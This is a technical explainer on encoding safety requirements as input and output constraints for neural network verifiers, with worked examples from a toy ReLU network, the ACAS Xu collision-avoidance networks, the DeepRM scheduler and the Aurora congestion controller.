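# Encoding safety properties of neural networks as constraints on their inputs

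## What is a verification query, and where does the safety property enter it?

Neural network verification uses software to prove how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some set. It complements testing, which checks only the individual inputs that someone tried. A verifier works on the whole set at once and, if it succeeds, either proves that the network never misbehaves on that set or finds a concrete input on which it does. As Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) stress in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, one run can settle the question for infinitely many inputs. These may include inputs that were never in the training data.

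Someone first has to specify the set of inputs, and the proof applies only to that set. It does not cover inputs that occur in practice but were left out. If the set includes inputs that cannot occur, the verifier may report one of them as a failure.

### The network and the query

A feedforward network arranges units in layers. Each unit multiplies the values it receives from earlier layers by weights, adds them up with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If the sum is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the unit is called active; if the sum is negative, ReLU outputs zero and the unit is called inactive. The output layer typically computes a weighted sum without an activation function. Training sets the weights, which are then fixed, so the trained network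 is a function N that maps a list of input numbers x to a list of output numbers N(x).

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) defines the verifier's task as a query with three parts: the network N, an input property P and an output property Q. The verifier must determine whether some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). P is a list of constraints on the inputs that describes the situation being examined. Q is a list of constraints on the outputs that normally describes unwanted outputs.

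A safety requirement holds if the output is acceptable for every input in a given situation. No program can check infinitely many inputs one by one, but it can search for a single exception, and proving that none exists proves the requirement. The person writing the query therefore puts the negation of the wanted behaviour into Q. SAT (for "satisfiable") means that the verifier found an input satisfying both P and Q, which it returns as a counterexample. UNSAT means that it proved there is no such input, so the network meets the requirement as encoded. However, if the constraints in P contradict each other, no input satisfies P, and the result is UNSAT for every network.

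The safety property enters the query in two places. P specifies when the requirement applies, and Q specifies what would violate it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and four turns, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. If the requirement is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course, Q consists of four inequalities joined by "and", because the clear-of-conflict score must be at most as large as each of the other four. If the requirement is that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away, its negation is that at least one of the four turns scores as low or lower, so the inequalities are joined by "or". Marabou,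 the verification engine that Kazak and colleagues used, takes P and Q as constraints joined by "and", so this second requirement is written as four queries, one per turn. It holds if all four come back UNSAT.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate all this with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and one output. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂. The first hidden layer computes

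h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)
h₂ = ReLU(−5x₁ + x₂ + 2)

At every input considered below h₂ is zero, so its contribution to the next layer drops out, and the rest of the network is

g₁ = ReLU(−2h₁ + 1)
g₂ = ReLU(3h₁ − 3)
y = g₁ − 2g₂

The output y should be positive for every input, so P is empty and Q is the negation of that requirement, y ≤ 0. For the input (1, 1), the first layer gives h₁ = ReLU(4) = 4 and h₂ = ReLU(−2) = 0. The second gives g₁ = ReLU(−7) = 0 and g₂ = ReLU(9) = 9, so y = −18. This satisfies Q, so the query is SAT and (1, 1) is a counterexample.

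If we add the input property x₁ = 1 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ −1, the sum inside h₁ becomes 2 + 2x₂, which is never above zero, so h₁ = 0. Then g₁ = ReLU(1) = 1, g₂ = ReLU(−3) = 0, and y = 1 throughout the range, so the answer is UNSAT. With the same network and the same Q, the claim that fails for some possible inputs holds for every input in this range.

Widening the range to −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0 changes the answer back to SAT, because at (1, 0) the network gives h₁ = 2, g₂ = 3 and y = −6. Just above x₂ = −1 the output is −3 − 4x₂, which falls to zero at x₂ = −0.75. A query whose range ends at −0.76 is therefore UNSAT and one whose range ends at −0.75 is SAT, so whoever picks the endpoint determines the answer, perhaps without knowing it.

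Both of these input properties describe a box, in which each input has its own range and no constraint ties one input to another. An input with only one permitted value has a range of width zero. A box with two inputs is a rectangle, so *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) calls the general case a hyperrectangle. Boxes are the simplest kind of input property, but many verifiers accept more. A linear constraint is an equality or inequality between weighted sums of variables. For example, x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −1 is linear, but x₁x₂ ≤ 3 is not, because it multiplies two variables.

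The box 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0 contains (1, 0), so the query is SAT. Adding the constraint x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −1 prevents the sum inside h₁ from exceeding zero, so y = 1 throughout the remaining region and the query becomes UNSAT. If the two inputs are sensor readings from a machine whose construction guarantees that inequality, the point (1, 0) lies in the box but never occurs. The described set contains every input that satisfies P, while the realistic set contains the inputs that can actually occur in the situation P is meant to describe. The verifier works only with the described set, and its answer doesn't show how well the two sets match.

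### A neighbourhood of a data point, or a situation

Most verification research has used a rather different kind of input property. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call adversarial robustness the most studied property, and its usual form is local robustness. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define a network as locally robust at a sample x⁰ of class c if it classifies every input within a distance ε of x⁰ as c. If distance means the largest change in any single input coordinate, these inputs form a small box centred on x⁰.

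*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for verifiers. One of the competition's benchmarks, for example, takes small colour images, each a list of 3,072 numbers, and lets every number shift by up to 1/255. An UNSAT answer shows that no change within that limit alters the classification of that one image, so each image needs its own query. Writing P doesn't require knowing what the picture shows, and a script can produce hundreds of such properties from a dataset.

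The other kind of input property selects inputs by what they mean. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so "the intruder is far away" becomes a lower limit on one input and ranges for the rest. The resulting set is not centred on any recorded flight and may contain encounters unlike any in the data, for which a guarantee is most desirable.

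Writing such a property requires inputs that a person can interpret. Pixels are unsuitable because no manageable list of ranges on 3,072 brightness values can express "a pedestrian is crossing". Eliyahu and colleagues argue that many networks for managing computer systems do have suitable inputs, because experts designed a fairly small number of them by hand, such as recent packet loss or the achieved throughput of a connection. They add that these networks tend to be small, which makes them feasible to verify, because the inputs already carry the useful information and presumably less processing remains to be done.

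Many of these networks are reinforcement-learning policies. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each state to maximize its total reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes that rule. Its inputs describe the current state and its outputs determine the action, such as which waiting job a cluster should start or what quality a video player should request for the next few seconds of video. Each action also affects the next state the network receives, a complication that image classifiers don't have.

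Describing situations requires judgement, because no dataset determines where "far away" begins. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that a safety property reflects the analyst's perspective, and they regard this as accepted practice in the field as long as domain knowledge supports it. Local robustness also requires a choice, the size of ε, but this is a single number with the same role for every sample.

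### How a verifier reaches an answer

The ReLUs make a query hard to decide. If we knew which units were active and which were inactive, the network would reduce to weighted sums, and linear programming could efficiently decide a query with linear constraints. So one way to decide a query is to split it into cases, one for each combination of active and inactive units.

The toy network has four ReLUs, each active or inactive, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. When x₁ is fixed at 1 and x₂ ranges from −2 to 0, the sum inside h₂ stays between −5 and −3, so h₂ is inactive and eight combinations remain. If h₁ and g₂ are active and g₁ is inactive, the output is −6 − 12x₂ and x₂ must be at least −0.5. A linear solver finds x₂ = 0 in this case and returns the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The answer can be UNSAT only if none of the eight cases contains a counterexample.

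With n ReLUs, the naive method has to check 2ⁿ cases in the worst case, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. The Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues delays splitting a ReLU into cases until it has to, and many ReLUs never need splitting. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear constraints, by letting ReLUs temporarily hold inconsistent values while the search repairs them one at a time.

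No known trick of this sort removes the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but an algorithm that always found one quickly would also quickly solve a large family of notoriously hard problems. One benchmark in the 2026 competition translates logical puzzles (can each variable be set to true or false so that every clause holds?) into ReLU networks for which a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Strictly speaking, NP-completeness applies to the search for a counterexample. Deciding whether a property holds for all inputs is co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2026) records for interval properties in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*.

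Another approach takes less computation and pushes ranges through the network instead of points. Given a range for each input, it uses simple arithmetic to compute, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's value. For x₁ = 1 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ −1, this proves y = 1 in the toy network without splitting. For −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0, it shows only that y lies between −6 and 1. This doesn't settle whether y can be negative, because the computed range may be wider than the true one.

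Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds because it ignores dependencies between quantities. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], with a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Both a and b lie in [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic bounds a + b by [−4, 4], even though a + b equals 2x₁ and therefore lies in [−2, 2]. Stronger methods such as CROWN keep each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, so the x₂ terms cancel. They enclose each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines.

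Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, meaning that its proofs are correct but it may return "unknown". A complete verifier returns a definite answer given enough time. Most of today's complete verifiers use branch and bound. They propagate bounds, and if the result is inconclusive, they split the problem, either by halving an input range or by fixing one ReLU as active or inactive, and then bound each part again.

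### What current tools can do

The best tools now follow this pattern at scale on graphics processors. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools in the main track of the 2026 competition, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances, 1,982 with UNSAT and 1,182 with SAT. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. The original verification of ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds per ACAS Xu instance. Eleven teams took part, up from the eight that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports for the year before.

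Most competition instances concern small neighbourhoods of data points, so a high score may not carry over to wide ranges on meaningful inputs. Size is not a reliable guide to difficulty either. Even on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

Verifiers also have bugs. The 2026 results list 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one early-stage tool, 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, and one from the winner. Anyone can expose a false SAT by running the network on the returned input, but a false UNSAT is much harder to catch. The organisers have a long-term goal of requiring tools to output a proof that others can check.

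Computers round numbers, so earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the input constraints in P by a tiny margin. Ladner and colleagues dropped that tolerance in 2026 because it changes the query. In the toy network, for example, the output is always positive when x₁ = 1 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ −0.76. Allowing an error of 0.01 in x₂ admits x₂ = −0.75, where the output is exactly zero and Q holds.

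## How is a situation described by fixing some inputs and bounding others?

A requirement usually starts as a sentence, such as "if half the cluster is idle and small jobs are waiting, start one of them". A verifier needs numerical limits on the inputs. Getting from the sentence to the limits takes five steps:

1. List every input with its unit and its legal range, meaning the lowest and highest value the network accepts.
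2. Decide for each input whether to fix it at one value, bound it within a range chosen for this property, or leave it free, so that only the legal range limits it.
3. Convert the numbers to the scale the network works on, which often differs from the physical one.
4. Write them down as the input property P.
5. Negate the wanted behaviour to get the output property Q.

The second step requires the most judgement. If the sentence gives an exact value for an input, the input is fixed at that value. If it describes a region ("far away"), or if many values express the same fact, the input gets a range. Inputs that the sentence doesn't mention should normally stay free, because the requirement is supposed to hold whatever their values are. Fixing one makes the query easier, but a proof then covers only the chosen value.

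A described set that contains the whole realistic set, and possibly more, is an over-approximation. UNSAT then proves the requirement for every realistic input, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning it lies outside the realistic set and cannot occur. A described set that lies inside the realistic set is an under-approximation. All of its counterexamples can occur, but UNSAT leaves some realistic inputs unchecked. If a box has one range too wide and another too narrow, counterexamples may be spurious and UNSAT also leaves some realistic inputs unchecked.

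### A job scheduler

DeepRM is a reinforcement-learning policy that decides which waiting job a computing cluster should start next. Kazak and colleagues checked it with Verily, a tool they built on top of Marabou. The network receives current CPU and memory use, the duration and resource needs of each job in a fixed-length queue, and the backlog (the number of jobs waiting behind that queue). It either picks a job from the queue or waits.

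The network receives all of this as a picture. Eliyahu and colleagues checked DeepRM again two years later with a successor tool called whiRL. They give the picture's size as (d × (M + 1) × 10 + backlog size) × 20, for d resources and a queue of M jobs. With two resources and a queue of five, that is 2 × 6 × 10 × 20 = 2,400 numbers, excluding the backlog. The cluster in the case study has ten units of CPU and ten of memory, so presumably the 10 counts units and the 20 counts time steps. A small job needs one unit of each resource for one step, while a large job needs all ten units of both for twenty steps.

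Kazak and colleagues wrote four requirements:

| Property | Resources in use | Queue | Wanted action | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50% of CPU and of memory | five small jobs | start one of them | SAT |
| A2 | none | one large job | start it | UNSAT |
| B1 | all | five small jobs | wait | SAT |
| B2 | all | five large jobs | wait | SAT |

Kazak and colleagues fixed the inputs that describe which jobs are waiting, what those jobs need, and the backlog. They could not fix the inputs for resource usage, because the network's input format allows a wide range of values for the same state of the cluster. For example, infinitely many inputs represent a CPU that is 50% utilised. The format allows this range to help people who view the input as a picture. The researchers therefore put a lower and an upper bound on each of these inputs, to keep it within the values that match the property.

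The description "50% utilised" leaves more than the cells' shades unspecified. If every unit has its own cell at every time step, whoever writes the query must also choose which five of the ten units are busy, and whether they are busy only now or for all twenty steps. A box gives each cell its own range, so it can describe one such layout exactly, but a different layout needs a different query.

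Q is easier to write. A1 fails if the network waits, so Q requires the score for "wait" to be at least as high as the score of every job. B1 fails if the network starts any job, so Q requires some job to score at least as high as "wait", which Marabou handles as one query per job. Both conditions assume that the scheduler takes the action with the highest score. DeepRM originally produced a probability for each action, and Eliyahu and colleagues trained a deterministic variant for their checks. For a scheduler that samples its action from these probabilities, the same inequalities would show only that the wrong action is the most likely.

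Only A2 held. The counterexample to A1 seems the most surprising, since five small jobs need five units of each resource, which is exactly what the cluster has left. B1 and B2 may matter less in practice. Kazak and colleagues warn that some of the systems they studied include separate checks that override the network, and a check that refuses jobs that don't fit would catch both violations.

In A2, P may also admit only one input, in which case running the network once would have been enough to check the property. The backlog is normally empty when the queue has room to spare, and an idle cluster may have only one possible picture, with every usage cell at zero.

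Fixing the backlog isn't a problem for the other three properties, because a counterexample found at one backlog is still a counterexample. If A1 had come back UNSAT, the proof would have applied only to that backlog, even though the sentence "start one of the small jobs" doesn't mention the backlog.

The later paper's account of these results contains a contradiction. Eliyahu and colleagues number the same four requirements 1 to 4, with property 1 covering the half-used cluster with five small jobs and property 2 the idle cluster with one large job. They then report counterexamples for properties 2, 3 and 4 and a proof of property 1, but they describe property 1 as the case in which all resources are free and a single large job is waiting, which is property 2 in their list. The description matches the 2019 result, so the number is probably wrong. The 2019 result can't prove this, however,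 because the 2021 network is the retrained variant.

### Why fixed inputs make a query fast

The DeepRM queries took a few seconds on average on a laptop. Kazak and colleagues expected this because fixing many inputs leaves the verifier a small space to search.

Fixing an input reduces the verifier's work by narrowing the range of the weighted sum inside each ReLU, although it doesn't remove any ReLUs. In the toy network, fixing x₁ at 1 kept h₂ inactive for every x₂ from −2 to 0. If x₁ could range from −1 to 1 instead, the sum inside h₂ could lie anywhere between −5 and 7, and the verifier might have to try the unit both as active and as inactive. In DeepRM, the fixed inputs contribute a constant to every sum in the first layer, so only the usage cells can change those sums.

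The network is also tiny, which helps explain the run time of seconds. Eliyahu and colleagues list DeepRM at 20 neurons, which allows at most 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of active and inactive units even before any inputs are fixed. The short run time is therefore weak evidence that fixing inputs would help in larger networks.

### Inputs that exist only for display

Kazak and colleagues noticed that some of DeepRM's inputs seem to have no bearing on the decision and to serve only to make the picture of the cluster readable. Yet changing only these inputs to certain values led the network to a bad decision, even though a person would see the same cluster in different colours.

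Whether this can happen in a running scheduler depends on which values DeepRM's code writes into the picture. Neither paper reports the values in its counterexamples. If the code uses only a few shades, or gives every cell of a running job the same shade, most of the box would lie outside the realistic set, because the box includes every value between the shades and lets each cell vary independently. The counterexamples to A1, B1 and B2 could then be spurious. If the code can produce any value in the range, the counterexamples are real, and DeepRM may make different decisions for two clusters in the same condition because they are coloured differently.

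A quick, partial test is to replace a counterexample's shades with ones that the code does produce and run the network again. If the bad decision persists, the failure is real. If it goes away, the property remains undecided, since some other permitted colouring may still trigger it.

Even a spurious counterexample shows that training did not teach the network to ignore a meaningless distinction. Kazak and colleagues conclude from this that the choice of inputs affects both how correct a network is and how easy it is to verify. A scheduler that received only "busy" or "free" for each cell could not be misled by differences in shade.

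The same authors followed this procedure for the video streamer Pensieve, fixing two inputs and bounding a third, until they reached inputs that depend on each other.

### Five inputs and 45 networks

The ACAS Xu networks take physical quantities, so the ranges are easier to read. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a burden for certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues report that the 45 networks replace this table and take up less than three megabytes. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the networks compress an early prototype. Most verification work on the networks concerns single pieces of advice rather than whole flights.

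Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft that carries the system, called the ownship, and the other aircraft, called the intruder. Five of them are inputs to the network. The software company MathWorks gives their legal ranges in its documentation, and Katz and colleagues give the ranges for each property:

| Input | Unit | Legal range | Properties 1 and 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
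| ρ, distance to the intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| θ, direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π | free | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| ψ, heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π | free | at least 3.10 |
| v_own, speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 | at least 1,145 | at least 980 |
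| v_int, speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 | at most 60 | at least 960 |

Properties 1 and 2 describe an intruder that is distant and much slower than the ownship. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. Lower scores are better, and the advice with the lowest score is chosen. Property 2 requires only that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, which would make it the worst advice. Property 3 describes an intruder directly ahead and approaching, and requires that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. None of these three properties fixes an input, but Property 4, which describes a slower intruder ahead flying in the same direction, fixes ψ at 0.

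Many of these limits are one-sided, and the legal range supplies the other side, so ρ in property 1 runs from 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, write the same property as a box with infinite bounds, which, read literally, includes intruders with a negative speed. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verification tool NNV, converts the property file into a list of five lower bounds, a list of five upper bounds and a set of output constraints, so every bound needs a sensible number.

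The range chosen for an input can extend beyond its legal range. Property 6 of Katz and colleagues allows ρ up to 62,000 feet, which is 1,240 feet more than the legal maximum. A proof over the longer range still covers the legal values, but a counterexample with ρ above the legal maximum would mean little.

In property 3, the limits on θ place the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. A heading ψ of π is exactly opposite to the ownship's, so ψ ≥ 3.10 allows deviations of up to about 2.4 degrees, but only to one side. Headings that deviate slightly to the other side have values just above −π, so the property leaves them out. Covering them requires a second query with ψ between −π and −3.10. Katz and colleagues describe a split range of this kind in property 6, where they join two intervals for θ with "or".

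Property 3 also excludes distances below 1,500 feet, which is a larger omission. CAISAR's *acas xu*, a manual page for a verification platform, lists the requirement of never advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is nearby, and an intruder 1,000 feet away is surely nearby. A proof of property 3 therefore covers only a small part of the situation that the requirement describes.

### From feet to the network's scale

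A distance in feet can be in the tens of thousands while an angle never exceeds 3.15. Training usually goes better when all inputs have similar sizes, so engineers normalise them first. For each input they subtract a mean and divide by a range:

normalised value = (original value − mean) / range

For ρ the mean is 19,791.091 feet and the range is 60,261 feet. The lower limit in property 1 becomes

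(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 36,156.6 / 60,261 = 0.6

and the legal maximum of 60,760 feet becomes about 0.6799. On the network's scale, the condition "the intruder is distant" therefore reads 0.6 ≤ ρ ≤ 0.6799.

The result explains why the distance threshold is as precise as 55,947.691 feet, a figure that nothing in aviation seems to single out as the point where an intruder becomes distant. The speeds also convert to round values. With a mean of 650 and a range of 1,100, the ownship's 1,145 feet per second becomes 0.45, and with a mean of 600 and a range of 1,200, the intruder's 60 becomes −0.45. Someone evidently chose round values on the network's scale and then converted them back to physical units.

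Most limits don't convert so neatly, so rounding matters. The lower limit of 1,500 feet in property 3, for example, becomes −0.303531 followed by more digits. Rounding this to −0.3035 raises the limit to about 1,501.9 feet, so the proof no longer covers encounters between 1,500 feet and that distance. Rounding lower limits down and upper limits up avoids this, but it admits a few inputs just outside the intended range.

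Outputs may need converting too. The ACAS Xu networks use one mean and one range for all five scores, so the threshold of 1,500 in property 1 must be converted with the same formula before it is used in Q. Properties 2 and 3 need no conversion because they only compare scores with one another, and shifting and scaling all five alike does not change their order.

A query with unconverted numbers still runs, because the network computes an output for an input of 55,947.691 just as it does for 0.6. The verifier then returns an answer about a region that does not correspond to any encounter.

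### Getting the direction of Q right

The convention that the lowest score wins has caused trouble. MathWorks notes that two equivalent versions of the networks exist. Its worked example states property 1 with the score for "clear of conflict" *above* a threshold, while Katz and colleagues have it below. Both can be correct if one version reverses the sign of the scores, but combining the property from one source with the network from the other would produce a meaningless query.

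*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes property 2 as requiring that the network not choose "clear of conflict" as the best action, and treats an output as unsafe when the score for that action is the lowest. The original property forbids the highest score, a discrepancy that a change of sign doesn't explain. "Clear of conflict" is sensible advice for a slow intruder more than ten miles away, so the reworded condition would count good behaviour as a violation.

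If the experiments used it as written, their results concern a different property from the one Katz and colleagues checked.

### Choosing the network is part of the description

The two remaining quantities are not inputs. They are the previous advisory and τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The designers picked nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100), and each of the 45 pairings of these values with the five advisories has its own network. Selecting a network therefore fixes both quantities, just as if they were fixed inputs.

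Katz and colleagues write N₂,₃ for the network with the second advisory in their list (a weak left turn) and the third value of τ (5 seconds). A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn by 3.

Property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. It leaves all five inputs free and specifies the situation entirely by selecting N₁,₉, the network for which τ is 100 seconds.

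It is easy to pick the wrong file because MathWorks's description of the file names conflicts with its own example. The description puts the index of τ first and that of the previous advisory second. In the example, file 3_2 is for a τ of 1 second and a previous weak right turn, which fits the opposite order and agrees with Katz and colleagues. Someone who followed the description to find that network would load file 2_3, which is for a previous weak left turn and a τ of 5 seconds.

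Katz and colleagues also chose which networks to check for each property. They checked property 1 on all 45, but property 2 only on the 36 whose previous advisory was a turn. Many of those 36 violate property 2, and Katz and colleagues came to accept this because the networks strongly favour repeating their last advisory. For property 3, they left out the three networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and whose τ was 60 seconds or more, presumably because an intruder dead ahead is no immediate danger if it will stay well above or below for at least another minute.

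Later users dropped these limits. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, following later work by the researchers who defined them, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. This is reasonable for comparing the speed of tools, but a counterexample to property 3 on one of the three added networks isn't necessarily a fault, since those researchers never required the property to hold there.

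### Box size and run time

As a rough check, the ACAS Xu results are consistent with the idea that a smaller box makes a query faster. The box for property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of the legal input space, and the box for property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. In the original experiments, queries for property 1 averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 networks where they finished, and queries for property 3 averaged 11 minutes on 42 networks. Property 7, which covers the entire legal input space, timed out.

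Property 5, which describes a nearby intruder approaching from the left, is an exception. Its box is less than a quarter the size of property 3's, yet verifying it on a single network took 5.4 hours. Part of the reason may be that the network must advise a strong right turn, so the verifier has to rule out four other advisories, whereas a violation of property 3 has only one form.

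## How wide should the ranges be?

Aurora is a reinforcement-learning policy for Internet congestion control, the task of deciding how fast a computer should send data. Sending too fast makes packets queue in the network or get lost, and sending too slowly wastes capacity. One natural requirement is that Aurora should not slow down when network conditions are excellent, but this doesn't specify which numerical values count as "excellent".

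Aurora's network receives three statistics for each of the last ten steps, 30 inputs in all. Eliyahu and colleagues described two kinds of conditions by giving all ten values of a statistic the same range:

| Statistic | Meaning | Lowest possible value | Excellent conditions | Heavy loss, short queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency gradient | how fast the delay is rising or falling | none | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
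| Latency ratio | delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far | 1 | 1.00 to 1.01 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Sending ratio | packets sent divided by packets that arrive | 1 | exactly 1 | at least 2 |

The last column describes a link with little room for queues, which drops packets instead of delaying them, so the delay stays low while losses rise.

The network's single output, a, raises the sending rate when positive and lowers it when negative. According to *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced Aurora, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + αa if a is zero or more and divides it by 1 − αa if a is negative, where α is a fixed scaling factor. The original network used an activation function that Marabou doesn't support, so Eliyahu and colleagues retrained it with ReLUs and obtained similar rewards.

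If the lowest delay so far is 50 milliseconds, a delay of 50.5 counts as excellent under these ranges, but a delay of 51 doesn't. Loss counts as heavy only once half the packets are lost. A link that loses 40% has a sending ratio of about 1.67 and falls outside the range, although most engineers would surely call that heavy too. Eliyahu and colleagues admit that their choice of constants is "fairly ad hoc", and they suggest trying several values to see which ones a property still holds for.

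### Which answers survive a change of width

If N and Q stay the same, any counterexample in a set of inputs is also in every superset. SAT on a set therefore implies SAT on every superset, and UNSAT implies UNSAT on every subset. But SAT on a wide set doesn't imply SAT on a narrower one, which may exclude every counterexample, and UNSAT on a narrow set doesn't rule out counterexamples among the inputs that a wider set would add.

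Aurora failed in both kinds of conditions. It could lower its rate when conditions were excellent, and it could keep its rate unchanged under heavy loss. The first counterexample still holds if a latency ratio of 1.05 counts as excellent, because the wider range contains the original one. Only someone who finds 1.01 too generous has reason to object. The strictest definition sets the gradient to 0 and both ratios to 1, which leaves a single input, so running the network once is enough to check it. If the rate falls there, the network violates the requirement whatever constants are chosen.

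A proof for one range also covers any narrower range, but not necessarily a wider one. For example, UNSAT for latency ratios up to 1.01 covers 1.005 but not 1.05. A proof is therefore most useful on the widest set of inputs for which the property holds. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) used whiRL 2.0, the successor to whiRL, to prove such a property for the job scheduler DeepRM. They let every resource-usage input range from 0 to 1 and proved that, when the queue is full of identical jobs, the network always scores starting the second job above waiting.

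This proof covers every level of usage and every way of colouring the cluster's picture. DeepRM therefore wrongly starts a job on a full cluster whatever shades its code writes, so those two failures are not spurious on this network. The proof also bears on the muddled numbering in the 2021 results. If both 2021 papers checked the same network, the half-used cluster with five small jobs must pass. That agrees with the number Eliyahu and colleagues printed, which suggests that the mistake was in their description.

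### Searching for the point where the answer flips

Because of the subset rule, widening a range step by step can change the answer only once, from UNSAT to SAT, so a binary search can find where it changes. In the toy network with x₁ = 1 and x₂ running from −2 to an endpoint u, the answer is UNSAT for u = −1 and SAT for u = 0. The midpoint, −0.5, gives SAT, so the change lies between −1 and −0.5. The next midpoint, −0.75, also gives SAT, and −0.875 gives UNSAT. Seven such queries narrow the interval from a width of 1 to less than 0.01.

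The result holds only for the ranges that stayed fixed during the search. If x₁ may run from 1 to 2, the flip for x₂ moves from −0.75 to −1.25. There is then no single widest safe box, because one box can allow more of x₁ and another more of x₂, with neither containing the other. Aurora's 30 inputs create more of these trade-offs, which is a good reason to widen the ranges for all ten values of a statistic together.

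Amir and colleagues automated two searches of this kind for Aurora. The first leaves the input ranges alone and moves the threshold in Q, which works for the same reason: a stricter Q admits fewer outputs. The user chooses a slack ε, which sets the latency gradient to between −ε and ε and the latency ratio to between 1 and 1 + ε, with the sending ratio fixed at 1. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

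1. Start with two thresholds, 0 and a very low number −M, and assume that the output can reach the first but not the second.
2. Ask the verifier whether the output can be at or below the midpoint.
3. If the answer is SAT, replace the upper threshold with the midpoint. If it is UNSAT, replace the lower one.
4. Stop when the two are closer together than a chosen precision η, and return the lower threshold b.

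Amir and colleagues already knew that Aurora might slow down in excellent conditions. The search, which took a few seconds, bounds the slowdown. The output always stays above b, so the new rate stays above the old rate divided by 1 + α|b|. This assumes that the sender uses the output directly. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) describes Aurora as drawing its action at random from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's output. In that case, b limits only the mean, and a single draw can fall below b.

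The second search adjusts the lower limit, L, of an input range. It keeps the latency limits, lets the sending ratio range from L to a user-chosen upper limit U, and sets Q to "the output is zero or more", meaning that Aurora fails to slow down. The search starts with L = 1 and bisects between 1 and U. It raises L after a SAT result, which shrinks the input set, and lowers L after an UNSAT result. It stops when the two ends of the bisection interval are at most 1 apart and returns the higher end. Aurora then provably slows down whenever all ten sending ratios lie between that value and U.

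A gap of 1 is coarse on this scale, since going from 1 to 2 means going from losing no packets to losing half of them. Both algorithms as printed also have a small flaw, because neither queries the endpoint it assumes to be UNSAT. If every midpoint comes back SAT, the first returns −M and the second returns U without proof. One extra query on the returned value would fix this.

To see what such limits reveal, Amir and colleagues trained several Aurora networks on the same data until their average reward was close to the original's. Despite their similar rewards, the networks failed in different ways. For some, only the proportion between the highest and lowest sending ratios mattered, and they made the right decision whenever the highest was less than twice the lowest. For others, the absolute values mattered. Such a network always slowed down when the ratios lay between 1 and some value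 m, but did not always do so when the range extended slightly beyond m.

Amir and colleagues don't mention another problem with the networks of the second kind. The range from 1 to m includes the history in which all ten ratios equal 1. If the latency limits were the same as in the search, that history describes excellent conditions, and by the subset rule these networks always slow down there too.

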